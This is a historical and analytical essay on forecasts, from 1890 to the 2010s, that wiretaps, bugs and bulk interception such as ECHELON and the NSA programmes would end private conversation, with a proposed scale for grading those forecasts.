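# Predictions that new technology would end private conversation, and what happened

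## What would the end of private conversation mean, and how can a forecast of it be scored?

Private conversation is speech, or an exchange of messages, whose content reaches only the people the participants chose. Forecasts that new technology will end it go back at least to 1890, when the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded to the camera and other recent inventions with an article in the *Harvard Law Review* calling for a "right to privacy". Telephone taps, hidden microphones, computers and, most recently, artificial intelligence have each prompted new warnings. The historian Sarah Igo (2015), in *The Beginnings of the End of Privacy*, lists eight American books on the subject from 1959 to 1969, beginning with *The Eavesdroppers* and ending with *The Death of Privacy*.

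People still hold private conversations, so in the simplest sense the forecasters were wrong. But since 1890, states and companies have gained ways of listening that nobody had then. How a forecast should be scored depends on what the forecaster claimed would happen, to whom, and by when, and few forecasters made this clear.

### What counts as private, and how others listen in

Laws that punish eavesdropping have to define private conversation precisely. Under New South Wales' *Surveillance Devices Act 2007 No 64* (2007), a conversation is private if the circumstances reasonably suggest that at least one speaker wants nobody else to listen without everyone's consent, unless the parties "ought reasonably to expect that it might be overheard by someone else". In the United States, the federal code's *§ 2510. Definitions* also relies on expectation, protecting spoken words when the speaker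 shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting them. According to the Justice Department's *1044. Definitions*, a note for prosecutors, that expectation is normally justifiable in a home or an office but not in a jail cell or an open field.

Legal definitions that depend on whether people reasonably expect to be overheard are awkward for forecasting. If a technology spread so far that everyone had that expectation, fewer conversations would count as private, and eavesdropping on them might break no rule. A definition based on whom the words actually reach avoids this problem.

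A wiretap intercepts a call or message on its way between the parties, usually through access to the line or the company that runs it. A bug is a hidden microphone that picks up speech in a room. In bulk interception, an agency collects communications in mass and searches them for targets afterwards. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. Client-side scanning gets around this protection by checking the content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption.

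In the remaining method, one of the participants makes the recording, so no outsider is needed at first. In New South Wales, a person who secretly records their own private conversation can go to prison for up to five years. The general rule there is all-party consent, meaning that everyone in the conversation must agree, but the exceptions are wide. A participant may record without the others' agreement to protect their own lawful interests, or if they do not intend to pass the recording to outsiders. A participant can also wear a bug. Time's 1966 essay *In Defense of Privacy* describes a woman working for the American tax authorities who wore a tiny transmitter in her underwear while talking to the people she was investigating.

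Metadata, the record of who communicated with whom, when and from where, is a borderline case. Collecting it leaves the content private, although a list of calls to a cancer clinic reveals a good deal about the caller.

### Four claims inside one forecast

"Private conversation will end" can mean that a method of listening will exist (capability), that somebody will use it (deployment), that it will cover most people (reach), or that people will talk differently because of it (effect). Each of these can be true while the next is false.

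Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, separated what would be technically possible from what would be legal in a 1968 forecast that *We'd have come up with the answers* (2019) reproduces. By 2018, he wrote, a researcher at a console would be able to combine shop, school and social security records to study the purchases of people with low IQs and an unemployed relative. Pool asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do this, but declined to answer. Americans were already fighting over that question. In 1965 the Social Science Research Council proposed a national data centre that would pool the files of the Census Bureau, the tax service and three other agencies. Protests defeated the plan and, as Igo recounts, similar ones in 1967 and 1970. Also in 1970, Malcolm Warner and David Stone, writing for a British publisher, judged that organisations already had the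 technical power for an Orwellian society. The data centre plans concerned records rather than conversations, but they show a capability that nobody deployed in the form its promoters wanted.

Police wiretapping in the United States is deployed but reaches few people. Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, or about one for every 200,000 residents. Each tap also catches whoever talks to the target, and the busiest one in a state case took in 315,815 messages. The people overheard therefore far outnumber the orders, but they are still a small part of the country. The average tap cost $92,963, and at that price tapping every resident would cost more than $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year.

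The telephone company is an example of reach without much effect. To deliver calls, it has to know when each customer rang and which number, so it has this information about everybody with a phone. People still ring their doctors and their lovers. Some do hold back, which writers on surveillance call a chilling effect, but this is hard to measure because nobody records the calls people decide not to make.

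The four claims do not always come true in that order. Someone who wrongly believes that a room is bugged talks as guardedly as someone who is right about it, so a technology can have the effect before it has the reach. The effect can also be one that nobody expected. According to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), the historian Jill Lepore went back to a 1968 volume of predictions about 2018, to which Pool contributed, and found that most of the predicted machines now exist and that most have had consequences "wildly different" from the expected ones.

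### Private from whom, and since when

Forecasters also need to specify who would be listening. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who worked on the question at the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates social privacy, which people lose when members of their own communities learn things about them, from institutional privacy, which they lose when governments and companies do. He argues that over the past two centuries technology has mostly increased social privacy and reduced institutional privacy.

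The case for rising social privacy starts from pre-industrial life, when most families slept in a single room, few people met strangers, and anyone who could not read had to take every question to somebody they knew. Gossip enforced strict norms, and neighbours' disapproval could be dangerous for people living near subsistence. As people grew richer, they could afford extra bedrooms, and also envelopes, which many Americans did without until the later nineteenth century. Trains and cars let people meet out of sight of their families, and the telephone let them talk to a lover without the village knowing. Privacy from institutions meanwhile declined. A king of France in 1400 would have struggled even to count his subjects, whereas a modern state or company can hold detailed files on millions of people. Garfinkel attributes this partly to abuse of power and partly to information being "lumpy":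 the telephone company cannot connect a call without learning whom the customer called.

Garfinkel guesses that most people have gained on balance. Few would accept the social privacy of the past to regain its institutional privacy, and people who can ask either a friend or a search engine an embarrassing question often choose the search engine. The second reason is weaker, since people can only weigh the losses they know about, and users of a free service seldom know what the company does with their data. Garfinkel also makes large exceptions for East Germans under the Stasi and Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The distinction between social and institutional privacy matters a great deal for conversation, because the same phone call can be more private from the family than a talk in the kitchen but less private from the state.

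People who pick different starting dates reach opposite verdicts about privacy. Time called privacy "a relatively new value", noting that feudal lords lived in a crowd of servants and relatives and that the rooms of grand houses opened into one another until the eighteenth century. *Is Privacy a Modern Phenomenon?* (Jay Stanley, 2013) quotes the writer William Deresiewicz making the same point about medieval households that did all their business in one room. By that standard, a couple behind a closed bedroom door has privacy that a lord lacked. The journalist Richard Rovere, in The American Scholar's *The Invasion of Privacy*, started instead from a thinly settled America where government had little part in daily life and people had only their own eyes and ears to learn what others were doing. Compared with that America, every tapped line is a loss of privacy.

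Comparisons over short periods can be just as misleading. Authorised American wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, and by 24 percent between 2024 and 2025 alone. Part of that one-year drop occurred because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of cases in 2024, which raised that year's total. The fairest baseline for a forecast is the year the forecaster made it, since the forecast is a claim about change from that point.

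### The scale

Five grades cover the possible outcomes.

| Grade | When a forecast earns it |
|---|---|
| Came true | What the forecaster claimed happened, in the time given or clearly implied, to the people the forecaster had in mind |
| Came true in some places | It happened to most people in at least one country or group, but not generally |
| Came true only as capability | The method works, and someone may use it on chosen targets, but the predicted spread or change in behaviour did not follow |
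| Did not come true | The time ran out and the predicted outcome had not arrived, even as a working capability |
| Cannot be scored | The forecaster left out the date, the listener or the test, or the evidence is still secret |

A forecast should be graded on what it claimed. Pool predicted only what computers would be able to do, and a computer in 2018 could plainly do it, so his forecast came true whether or not anybody ran the query. A prediction that officials would run it on everyone would get a lower grade on the same facts.

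An undated forecast can come true but can never strictly fail, so grading such forecasts only when they succeed would make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. A grade is reasonable when the warning concerned a particular device that has since been on sale for decades, because "soon" has passed on any reading, but usually not when it concerned privacy in general. The grades also record what happened, not whether the warning was useful, so a self-defeating forecast, which prompts people to prevent what it predicts, scores no better than a false alarm.

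### A headline from 1967

On 17 August 1967 the *Salina Journal*, a Kansas newspaper, ran the headline "Enjoy Your Privacy; It'll Be Gone In a Few Years". Gizmodo's *Enjoy Your Privacy; It'll Be Gone In A Few Years (1967)* recounts that the article came from the *New York Times* and quoted Harry Kalven Jr., a law professor at the University of Chicago. A New Zealand paper had printed the same story a day earlier. That version, N.Z. Press Association's *Year 2000*, forecast "the virtual disappearance of privacy" for the year 2000, which was 33 years away rather than a few.

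Kalven's own essay is more careful than either version. It appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* with the first papers of a commission chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. Bell's first aim for the commission was to sketch several "hypothetical futures", partly because any single projection might be wrong. Kalven, who described his contribution as a road "from forecast to fantasy", was confident that by 2000 it would be possible to keep a man under constant surveillance without his ever knowing. He was nearly as confident that people would live with the possibility of surveillance and never be sure. He was more cautious about how widely the technology would be used, writing that it "may become a commonplace" among employers, business rivals, estranged spouses, insurers and the idly curious. The sentence that the newspapers quoted, in which the whole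 community becomes the equivalent of an army barracks, is about how far surveillance would reach, and it also contains a "may". Kalven went on to discuss other threats, such as welfare offices and lenders that demand personal details and computers that combine them into dossiers. The second part of his essay covers counter-measures, including new law and better public understanding of what privacy is worth. A 1968 article, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Family Life to Be Altered Greatly by 21st Century (1968)*, kept this condition, predicting that some privacy would be left only if society took steps to preserve it.

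The headline drops the "may", the condition and the year. It also doesn't specify who would be listening, and a Gizmodo writer looking back in 2010 could not tell whether the threat was supposed to come from the government or the neighbours. Nor does it define "gone". One reader could conclude that the forecast failed, because Americans in 1975 still talked freely at home and Congress had just passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which barred federal agencies from keeping secret systems of files. Another could conclude that it succeeded, because the Act revealed more than 8,000 federal record systems, a scale that the *Los Angeles Times* wrote no critic of government snooping had suggested. The headline cannot be scored because it gives no basis for choosing between these conclusions.

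Kalven's capability claim is easier to score, because it has a year and a fairly clear test, which a police force willing to spend enough on one suspect could meet well before 2000. To make the barracks sentence a resolvable forecast, one that can later be judged true or false, he would have had to add a date and a test, for example that by the end of 2000 most American adults would each year have at least one conversation at home or by telephone overheard by somebody they did not choose. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed a hundred innovations likely within thirty-three years. Their list was precise enough for a panel to judge item by item, as Richard Albright described in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Even so, their item on snooping, "new and possibly pervasive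 techniques for surveillance", would be hard for any panel to judge because of the word "possibly".

### Two limits on the scores

The forecasts that people remember are not a random sample. Gizmodo's writer chose the Salina headline because it "caught my eye", and the titles on Igo's list are ones that raised an alarm. Forecasts of little change, such as an official's 1964 prediction that telephones would go on much as before, don't get reprinted. Later writers enjoy both forecasts that failed badly and ones that came true, and bloggers still write about Pool because he was prescient, so the bias runs in both directions. A count of how many famous forecasts earned each grade is therefore poor evidence of how often such forecasts come true.

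Secrecy also makes forecasts hard to score. Anyone judging the decade's warnings in 1970 would have had to rely on what agencies admitted. Igo relates that once agencies had to publish inventories, some turned out to have been keeping secret files and others did not know what they held. Those disclosures took only a few years, but an intelligence service can hide a programme for decades. Even the best public series is incomplete. The annual count by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts leaves out every interception under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Such gaps mostly lead people to underestimate how much listening took place, so the grades "did not come true" and "came true only as capability" are the most likely to need revising when the archives open.

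## Did wiretaps and hidden microphones end private conversation?

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), Warren and Brandeis warned that "numerous mechanical devices" might soon make a verse of the Gospels come true, so that words whispered in a closet would be "proclaimed from the house-tops". They did not name the devices. Most of the article concerns newspapers and "instantaneous photographs", and the intruder they had in mind was a gossip reporter. They also argued that courts could already restrain anyone who used a modern device to reproduce "scenes or sounds", and that spoken words deserved as much protection as written ones.

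Within a generation people were using such a device. In 1911 the private detective William Burns hid a dictograph, an office intercom, under a couch in an Ohio hotel while one of his agents, posing as a businessman, offered bribes to state legislators. A stenographer in the next room wrote down what they said, and the notes led to several convictions. The New Republic recounts this in a review of *The Listeners*, a history of American wiretapping by Brian Hochman of Georgetown University. In 1916 New Yorkers learned that their own police tapped hundreds of telephones a year, partly to suppress labour activism.

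### Brandeis and the bootlegger

Brandeis was a justice by the time wiretapping reached the Supreme Court. Federal Prohibition agents suspected Roy Olmstead of running a large liquor business by telephone in Washington state. According to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), a lineman tapped eight telephones, at least six agents listened for nearly five months, and their notes filled 775 typed pages, although Washington law made wiretapping a crime.

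Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the majority, held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply. He reasoned that the agents had only listened, without entering a house or taking anything, and that a person who installs a telephone "intends to project his voice to those quite outside". Taft added that Congress could pass a law to keep intercepted calls out of federal trials, but judges could not do so by stretching the Constitution. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, calling the practice "dirty business".

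In his own dissent, Brandeis returned to the verse he had quoted in 1890. The government, he wrote, now had means "far more effective than stretching upon the rack" to reveal in court what people whispered in the closet. He now feared listening by the state, and he expected its methods to improve. Officials might one day reproduce a man's papers in court without removing them from the drawer, show a jury "the most intimate occurrences of the home", and perhaps explore thoughts that nobody had expressed. He also explained that tapping one person's line means tapping everyone who calls that person and everyone that person calls.

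The 775 pages also show why tapping did not spread faster. About seven men spent five months monitoring eight telephones. The number of people available to listen, translate and read limits surveillance, and in 1928 that limit was low. Thirty years later Richard Rovere argued in The American Scholar that machines had removed the limit, since they could monitor "innumerable phones" with nobody waiting for a call. He reported that some authorities believed eavesdroppers were monitoring hundreds of thousands of telephones on any given day. With automatic recorders, nobody had to wait for a call, but somebody still had to listen to the tapes.

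### A microphone in an olive

Congress acted on Taft's suggestion in 1934, but its wording left a loophole. Section 605 of the Communications Act said that no one could intercept a message "and divulge" it, so officials could argue that tapping was legal if they kept what they heard secret. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1937, but little changed. When Samuel Dash, a former Philadelphia prosecutor, published *The Eavesdroppers* in 1959, federal prosecutors had brought one person to trial for wiretapping in 25 years. Dash reported that New York police planted as many as 100 illegal taps a day. New York's prosecutors called his account of their city false. Chicago had more than 40 officers who did nothing but tap wires, although Illinois banned wiretapping. In 1950s New York, private detectives tapped more lines to catch cheating spouses than the police did to gather evidence, according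 to The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?*, another review of Hochman's book.

In 1957 the Supreme Court confirmed that the federal ban on wiretapping also covered state police. The ban did not cover hidden microphones, so eavesdroppers who wanted to stay within the law had a reason to switch from wiretaps to bugs, which the transistor had just made small and cheap.

In February 1965, Hal Lipset, a San Francisco private detective, showed senators how small a hidden microphone could be. He brought a martini glass to a subcommittee chaired by Edward Long of Missouri, a critic of government eavesdropping. The imitation olive in the glass had room for a transmitter, with a microphone in place of the pimento and a toothpick as the aerial. Near the end of his testimony, Lipset played back his own opening statement. Newspapers across the country carried the story.

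The recording had come from a microphone that Long had agreed in advance to let him hide in a flower arrangement. The olive was for show, and gin would have short-circuited it. *Wiretapping's origins might surprise you*, the ABA Journal's introduction to an interview with Hochman, states that nobody had ever built a working prototype. A 1960s Time article, reposted by the bug-sweeping firm Advanced Electronic Security Company, dismissed tales of bugged olives in a Moscow bar because the drink would deflect the sound and ordinary bugs would work better there.

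The 1968 wiretap law made it a crime to make, sell or own equipment designed mainly for secret listening. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1060* lists the devices the Senate had in mind, starting with the "martini olive transmitter". The list also includes the spike mike, a microphone on a rod for pushing through a wall, and microphones disguised as wristwatches and cigarette packs. The senators were wrong about the olive, but the trade in listening devices was real and detectives used the others on the list, so the olive is weak evidence that the alarm about secret listening was false.

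### The warnings of 1966

John Neary's *The Big Snoop*, the cover story of Life magazine on 20 May 1966, named an olive in its opening paragraph as a place where a bug "may wind up". Neary concluded that "no one can be certain any longer that his home is his castle" and that legal controls were "all but nonexistent". He was nearly right about the legal controls. Eight states banned wiretapping, five allowed it under court order, Louisiana allowed only the police to do it, and elsewhere the law was silent or unclear.

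Neary's evidence for the first claim was mostly a portrait of Bernard Spindel, a freelance tapper with clients in business and organised crime. Spindel earned $350 for a Saturday in Manhattan, when he spent two and a half hours searching a café for police microphones, found none, and then bugged an apartment for a client in trouble with a government agency. For about $2,500, he and an assistant would spend two or three days checking a company's offices for bugs. He could have targeted almost anyone, but he could only work on a few places at a time. Life's article showed that private bugging was easy to buy and hard to punish, but it had no figures on how many homes were bugged.

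Time's *All About Eavesdropping* republished parts of the story in 2013 and called it "eerily prescient", because Americans had just learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting metadata about their calls. Neary had warned about microphones in rooms and taps on lines, so the 2013 news matched the mood of his story more than its claims.

Justice William O. Douglas made the broadest forecast in December 1966, in his dissent from *Osborn v. United States*. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a lawyer, Osborn, who had discussed paying a juror in a case against the union leader Jimmy Hoffa. Osborn was talking to a man he trusted, who was secretly working for the government and carrying a recorder. Douglas wrote that "we are rapidly entering the age of no privacy", in which everyone would be "open to surveillance at all times" and nobody would have secrets from government.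 He listed bugs in offices and bedrooms, peepholes in men's lavatories, lie detectors, and computers that could pick out "the offbeat people of the Nation" at the press of a button. Few of his examples needed much new technology, and the recording of Osborn depended on an informer.

### Katz, Title III and the spies

Within two years, the law that Neary and Douglas had described no longer applied. FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth that Charles Katz, a Los Angeles gambler, used to pass on bets. Because they had not broken into anything, this was not a search under *Olmstead*. In *Katz v. U.S.* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Katz's conviction and abandoned that rule. It held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and that agents who wanted to listen had to get a judge's approval first.

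Senator Long wanted to go further and ban almost all wiretapping, and President Lyndon Johnson supported a ban with an exception for national security. After the riots of 1967, Senator John McClellan of Arkansas, a segregationist, added police wiretapping powers to a popular crime bill. The bill passed in June 1968, soon after Robert Kennedy's assassination. Title III of the Act made private tapping and bugging a crime, but let federal agents tap with a judge's warrant and let states that passed their own laws do the same. Police had to try other methods first, and a warrant lasted 30 days unless a judge extended it. In an emergency they could listen for 48 hours before getting one. The Act also allowed what Osborn's visitor did, since it required only one participant's consent.

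Nobody knows how well the ban on private wiretapping worked, because nobody counted private taps before or after it. Federal prosecutors rarely use the section that covers equipment. A tracker of federal cases that reprints *18 USC Sec. 2512* listed two prosecutions under it for fiscal year 2026. So few cases could mean that hidden microphones are rare or that prosecutors seldom find out about them. Dash had found more than 60 Los Angeles detectives advertising wiretaps in the telephone directory, and that open trade could hardly continue under the new law.

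Title III did not settle whether the government needed a warrant to wiretap for national security. In June 1972 the Supreme Court held that it did when the target was a domestic group, and ten days later senators held the hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *Practices and Procedures of the Department of Justice for Warrantless Wiretapping* (1972). After Watergate, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Big Snoop*, the Senate created the Church Committee, named after Senator Frank Church, on 27 January 1975, and its reports documented violations of Americans' rights by the FBI and other agencies. The FBI had tapped Martin Luther King Jr.'s telephones and bugged his hotel rooms. In Operation SHAMROCK, the NSA and its predecessor had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams without warrants from three cable companies between 1945 and 1975. In another operation,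 MINARET, the NSA had searched international traffic for the names of Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War.

Congress responded in 1978 by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It required agents to get an order from a special court, which meets in secret, before they tapped a suspected spy inside the United States. The Act did not cover most spying on foreigners abroad.

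### Counting the taps

Title III also required courts to report every order, so public counts begin in 1968. Courts reported 174 orders, all from states, for the half-year after the law passed. The table's counts for later years come from EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders*, the *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics 1996*, the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*, the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The last column divides each count by the Census Bureau's population estimate.

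| Year | Orders authorised | Orders per million residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 301 | 1.5 |
| 1973 | 864 | 4.1 |
| 1980 | 564 | 2.5 |
| 1996 | 1,149 | 4.3 |
| 2004 | 1,710 | 5.8 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 12.9 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 6.8 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 5.1 |

Taps that police installed in 2025 ran for an average of 47 days. If police had installed every tap that judges authorised, about 220 would have been running on a typical day. The authorities Rovere cited had guessed at hundreds of thousands, including illegal taps. The average tap cost $92,963 for installation and listening, or roughly $2,000 a day. One 90-day tap in a Michigan drug case cost $2.8 million.

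Drug cases account for most of the fall since 2015. Orders that named narcotics as the most serious offence dropped from 3,292 to 887, while orders for all other offences barely changed, from 856 to 848. Some of the drop in drug orders may be relabelling, because about another third of applications in 2025 cited drugs alongside other crimes. Encryption, which police could not get past in 486 of the 2025 taps, may also have made wiretaps less attractive.

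These counts are too low by an unknown amount. They exclude intelligence taps under the 1978 Act and recordings made with one participant's consent, the method that caught Osborn. Prosecutors filed no details for 329 of the 2025 orders, in some cases to protect an ongoing investigation, and the courts' office omits reports that fail its quality checks. The counts also exclude illegal taps, which the Church Committee showed could go on for decades.

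The count also measures orders, whereas Brandeis was worried about people. In the late 1970s federal agents spent more than $1 million tapping the union leader Roy Williams and overheard more than 2,000 people. If every order in 2025 had caught 2,000 different people, which is surely too many for an ordinary drug case, the total would be about 3.5 million, or one resident in a hundred. The same calculation for 2015 gives about one in forty. Even on this generous estimate, court-ordered taps overheard only a small minority of Americans.

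### Did the 1968 law make tapping normal?

Hochman reads the same history less cheerfully. He argues that Americans resisted wiretapping surprisingly strongly until the 1960s, when the politics of "law and order" turned it into ordinary police work and Title III gave it the approval of Congress. McClellan defended the measure partly as a way to bug rooms where the Black activists Stokely Carmichael and H. Rap Brown were meeting. The share of Americans who approved of police tapping with a warrant rose from 46 percent in the late 1960s to nearly 70 percent in 1974. "Almost overnight," Hochman concludes, "what was embattled became mundane." In his account, private conversation was lost in a different way than the forecasters expected, because the public stopped objecting.

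The polls support Hochman on public acceptance of wiretapping, but the figures on its use are more mixed. The Nation repeats the finding that warrants increased fivefold after 1968, which matches the rise from 174 orders that year to 864 in 1973. The 1968 figure, however, covers only half a year, during which federal agents obtained no orders. From 1969, the first full year, to 1973, the increase was just under threefold. Orders then fell by more than a third, to 553 in 1979, although most Americans by then approved of wiretapping.

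The drug war fits Hochman's argument better. Federal orders rose from 81 in 1980 to 581 in 1996, while state orders, long the larger share, rose from 483 to 568. The federal campaign against drug crime produced most of the growth. Hochman is also right that tapping settled at a higher level than before. After ten years of decline, the 2025 count is still about double the average for 1980 to 1996.

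The rise in warrants after 1968 does not show that police listened to more calls, because some warrants must have replaced taps that police had previously placed without one. If Dash's figure of up to 100 illegal taps a day in New York was close to the truth, one city's police were tapping more telephones in the 1950s than all the country's courts authorised in 2015. Title III may then have made wiretapping respectable but also rarer. This is only a possibility, because Dash's number is an upper figure from anonymous informants.

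Hochman's strongest argument is that Black communities bore the worst of the drug-war wiretapping, which a national rate can hide completely. The annual reports do not give the race of the people overheard, so they can't be used to confirm or refute his argument. Reviewing his book, The Nation's critic asked whose indifference Hochman meant when he wrote that "no one seemed to care". A national rate can also hide differences between places. Judges in six states approved 81 percent of state orders in 2025, and Nevada had about 21 state orders per million residents, compared with 2.5 nationally. In 1995 the FBI asked for enough capacity to tap one in every hundred telephones in certain urban areas, but withdrew the plan after a public outcry.

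### The grades

Brandeis's prediction was the most accurate because it claimed the least. In 1928 he predicted that government would be able to bring the most intimate events of a home before a jury, and by 1954 this had come true. California police had hidden a microphone in a suspect's bedroom, and at the trial that convicted him, officers testified to what they had overheard. Brandeis gave no date for his remark about exploring unexpressed thoughts, and it remains unresolved.

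The 1890 warning was about newspapers listening in, and it gave no device or date, so the later history of police wiretaps neither confirms nor contradicts it.

Life's forecast came true only in the sense that a sufficiently determined enemy could bug almost any home, and still can. As far as anyone has shown, bugs did not spread through American homes in the decades that followed. Douglas was also right only about what was possible. He predicted that the change would come "rapidly," but that time has long since passed, and court-ordered taps never came close to covering everyone.

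The telegrams are the best evidence for giving Douglas's prediction a higher grade. When he wrote that nobody would have secrets from government, the NSA had been receiving Americans' international telegrams for years, and neither he nor the senders knew. He was nearly right about those telegrams at the time. But when the same people telephoned a friend across town, nobody was listening in all but a tiny fraction of cases, so his grade stays the same.

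## Was ECHELON as large as reported, and what came after it?

The NSA needed three cable companies to hand over Americans' telegrams, but it could intercept satellite traffic without such help. From the 1960s, telephone companies routed many international calls and telexes through Intelsat satellites, whose beams cover whole continents, so anyone under a beam with a large enough dish can pick up everything it carries. The NSA and its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand partners built ECHELON to do this. They divided the satellites among their ground stations, where computers compared each message with lists of names, numbers and keywords that the five agencies supplied. Analysts received the messages that matched.

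This was bulk interception, and by the late 1990s many Europeans believed that it covered every call, fax and email they sent.

### How the claim grew

The British journalist Duncan Campbell described the network in the *New Statesman* in August 1988. His informants included Margaret Newsham, who had worked for a contractor at Menwith Hill, an American listening station in Yorkshire. Campbell wrote that the agencies took in nearly all international satellite traffic to find the messages of people they had chosen. In *Secret Power* (1996), the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager explained how the keyword lists worked.

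The larger claim came from a study of police equipment, *An Appraisal of Technologies of Political Control*, by Steve Wright of the Omega Foundation, a British research group. He wrote it for the European Parliament's technology assessment office, which circulated it in January 1998. *An Appraisal* dealt largely with equipment such as riot weapons, but a short passage asserted that within Europe "all email, telephone and fax communications are routinely intercepted" by the NSA. Newspapers across the continent repeated the sentence, but left out Campbell and Hager's description of agencies picking some messages out of a large flow.

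Campbell then wrote his own report for the Parliament, *Interception Capabilities 2000* (1999). He concluded that the agencies could access almost every important kind of communication. Contrary to press reports, he pointed out, computers still could not pick out telephone calls by the words people spoke, even after thirty years of research. They could search text, recognise some targets' voices and follow particular numbers, but somebody had to listen to a call to learn what was said. That October, activists held a "Jam Echelon" day and urged people to fill their emails with suspicious words to overload the system.

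### The Parliament's inquiry

In July 2000 the Parliament set up a temporary committee to find out whether ECHELON existed. The committee heard from telecommunications and data protection officials, journalists, lawyers and former intelligence employees, but it could not compel anyone to testify. Planned talks in Washington with the Commerce Department's Advocacy Center, which helps American firms win foreign contracts, did not take place. The committee's rapporteur, the German Social Democrat Gerhard Schmid, therefore worked from clues, as he explained in *Report on the existence of a global system* (2001). He looked for sites that were closed to the public and had antennas of the type and size needed to receive signals from civilian satellites. He also compared declassified American documents with the accounts of Campbell, Hager, Newsham and others.

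The European Parliament's *Echelon interception system*, a summary of the committee's work, reports that the committee had no formal proof but concluded that the network's existence was "no longer in doubt". Its purpose was to intercept private and commercial messages rather than military ones. The committee also judged that the system was "probably not nearly as extensive" as some of the press had assumed, partly because satellites carried only a very small share of communications in regions with heavy traffic. Most of the rest went by cable, which the five states could tap only to a limited extent. They also had too few people to analyse the traffic, so detailed monitoring of all of it was "impossible in practice".

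Business leaders had feared that the NSA was stealing secrets for American companies. American sources told the committee that 5 percent of the intelligence gathered from non-public sources served economic purposes, and that it could help American industry win contracts worth up to $7 billion. But the committee found no proven case of the network giving a company an advantage over its competitors.

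Schmid compared an unencrypted email to a letter without an envelope and urged individuals as well as firms to encrypt their messages. The committee did not oppose interception as such, and asked the member states to pool their interception resources under parliamentary supervision. It adopted the report by 27 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, and on 5 September 2001 the full Parliament approved the resolution by 367 votes to 154, with 34 abstentions.

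The committee's method was much better at finding satellite stations than cable taps. Anyone on a public road can photograph a thirty-metre dish, but a tap inside a telephone exchange can't be seen from outside. The committee had good grounds for saying that satellites carried a small share of the traffic. It had weaker grounds for believing that the agencies could reach little of the rest, because it would probably have found no evidence of taps even if the agencies had been tapping many cables.

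### What Snowden's documents showed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. Two years later Campbell published an NSA newsletter from the collection in The Intercept. It described ECHELON as the part of a satellite programme, begun in 1966, that collected and processed Intelsat traffic. The committee had therefore been right about the network's existence and its target, and probably right about its name.

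By 2013, however, satellites mattered much less. PRISM, one of the first programmes that journalists reported, collected messages from American internet companies. Hundreds of millions of people outside the United States now kept their mail and chats with a few of these companies, a practice that had barely begun in 2001. An NSA analyst chose an email address or other identifier belonging to a foreigner abroad, and the company had to hand over that account's messages. An NSA slide named nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The first press reports described direct access to the companies' servers, but the companies denied this and later official accounts supported them. In 2011 the court that oversees this surveillance put the NSA's collection at more than 250 million internet communications a year, about nine-tenths of them from the companies and the rest from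 cables.

GCHQ, the British partner agency, tapped cables on a larger scale than the committee had thought possible. The Guardian reported that by 2012 GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables and could process traffic from at least 46 at a time. Many transatlantic cables come ashore in Britain, so GCHQ could tap them close to home. Under the programme, called Tempora, it could hold the content of messages for three days and the metadata for thirty.

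The committee's point about staff held up better. The Guardian also reported that GCHQ and the NSA had assigned 550 analysts to this material, and that GCHQ handled 600 million "telephone events" a day. That is more than a million a day for each analyst, so nearly all of the sorting had to be automatic.

Inside the United States, the NSA collected metadata from telephone companies every day. AlterNet's *NSA Collected Data on Millions of Americans Just to Investigate 248 People* (2014) put the coverage at practically all American phone records. That was probably too high, since officials told the Washington Post in February 2014 that the share had fallen below 30 percent because the NSA had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones. The 248 people in the title are those whose records the NSA searched for in 2013, but the searches covered many more people, because until January 2014 analysts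 could follow a number's contacts three steps out. If everyone phoned forty other people, one search could take in about 65,000 numbers.

The agencies built much of this, though not all, after the Parliament's vote, which came six days before the attacks of 11 September 2001. That October, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some communications and phone records without the court orders that the 1978 law required. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, later revealed that in 2003 the company had fitted equipment in a San Francisco exchange that copied internet traffic into a locked room for the NSA. Schmid's committee could hardly have foreseen these decisions. It is still unclear how much cable traffic the five states were already collecting in 2001.

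### Recording a whole country

The programme closest to the old claims about Europe came to light in March 2014, when The Washington Post reported that the NSA could record "100 percent" of a foreign country's telephone calls and keep each one for thirty days. The system had reached full strength against its first country in 2011. Analysts could listen to calls that a person had made before anyone suspected them, whereas an ordinary wiretap starts only after police have picked a target.

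In May 2014 The Intercept named one of the countries as the Bahamas, where the NSA was recording virtually every mobile phone call, apparently without the Bahamian government's consent. According to the documents, the NSA had exploited access that the Drug Enforcement Administration had obtained for lawful wiretaps. The Intercept withheld the name of a second country, which WikiLeaks then identified as Afghanistan. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that the Afghan government had shut down an important programme the day after the press exposed it. He did not name the programme.

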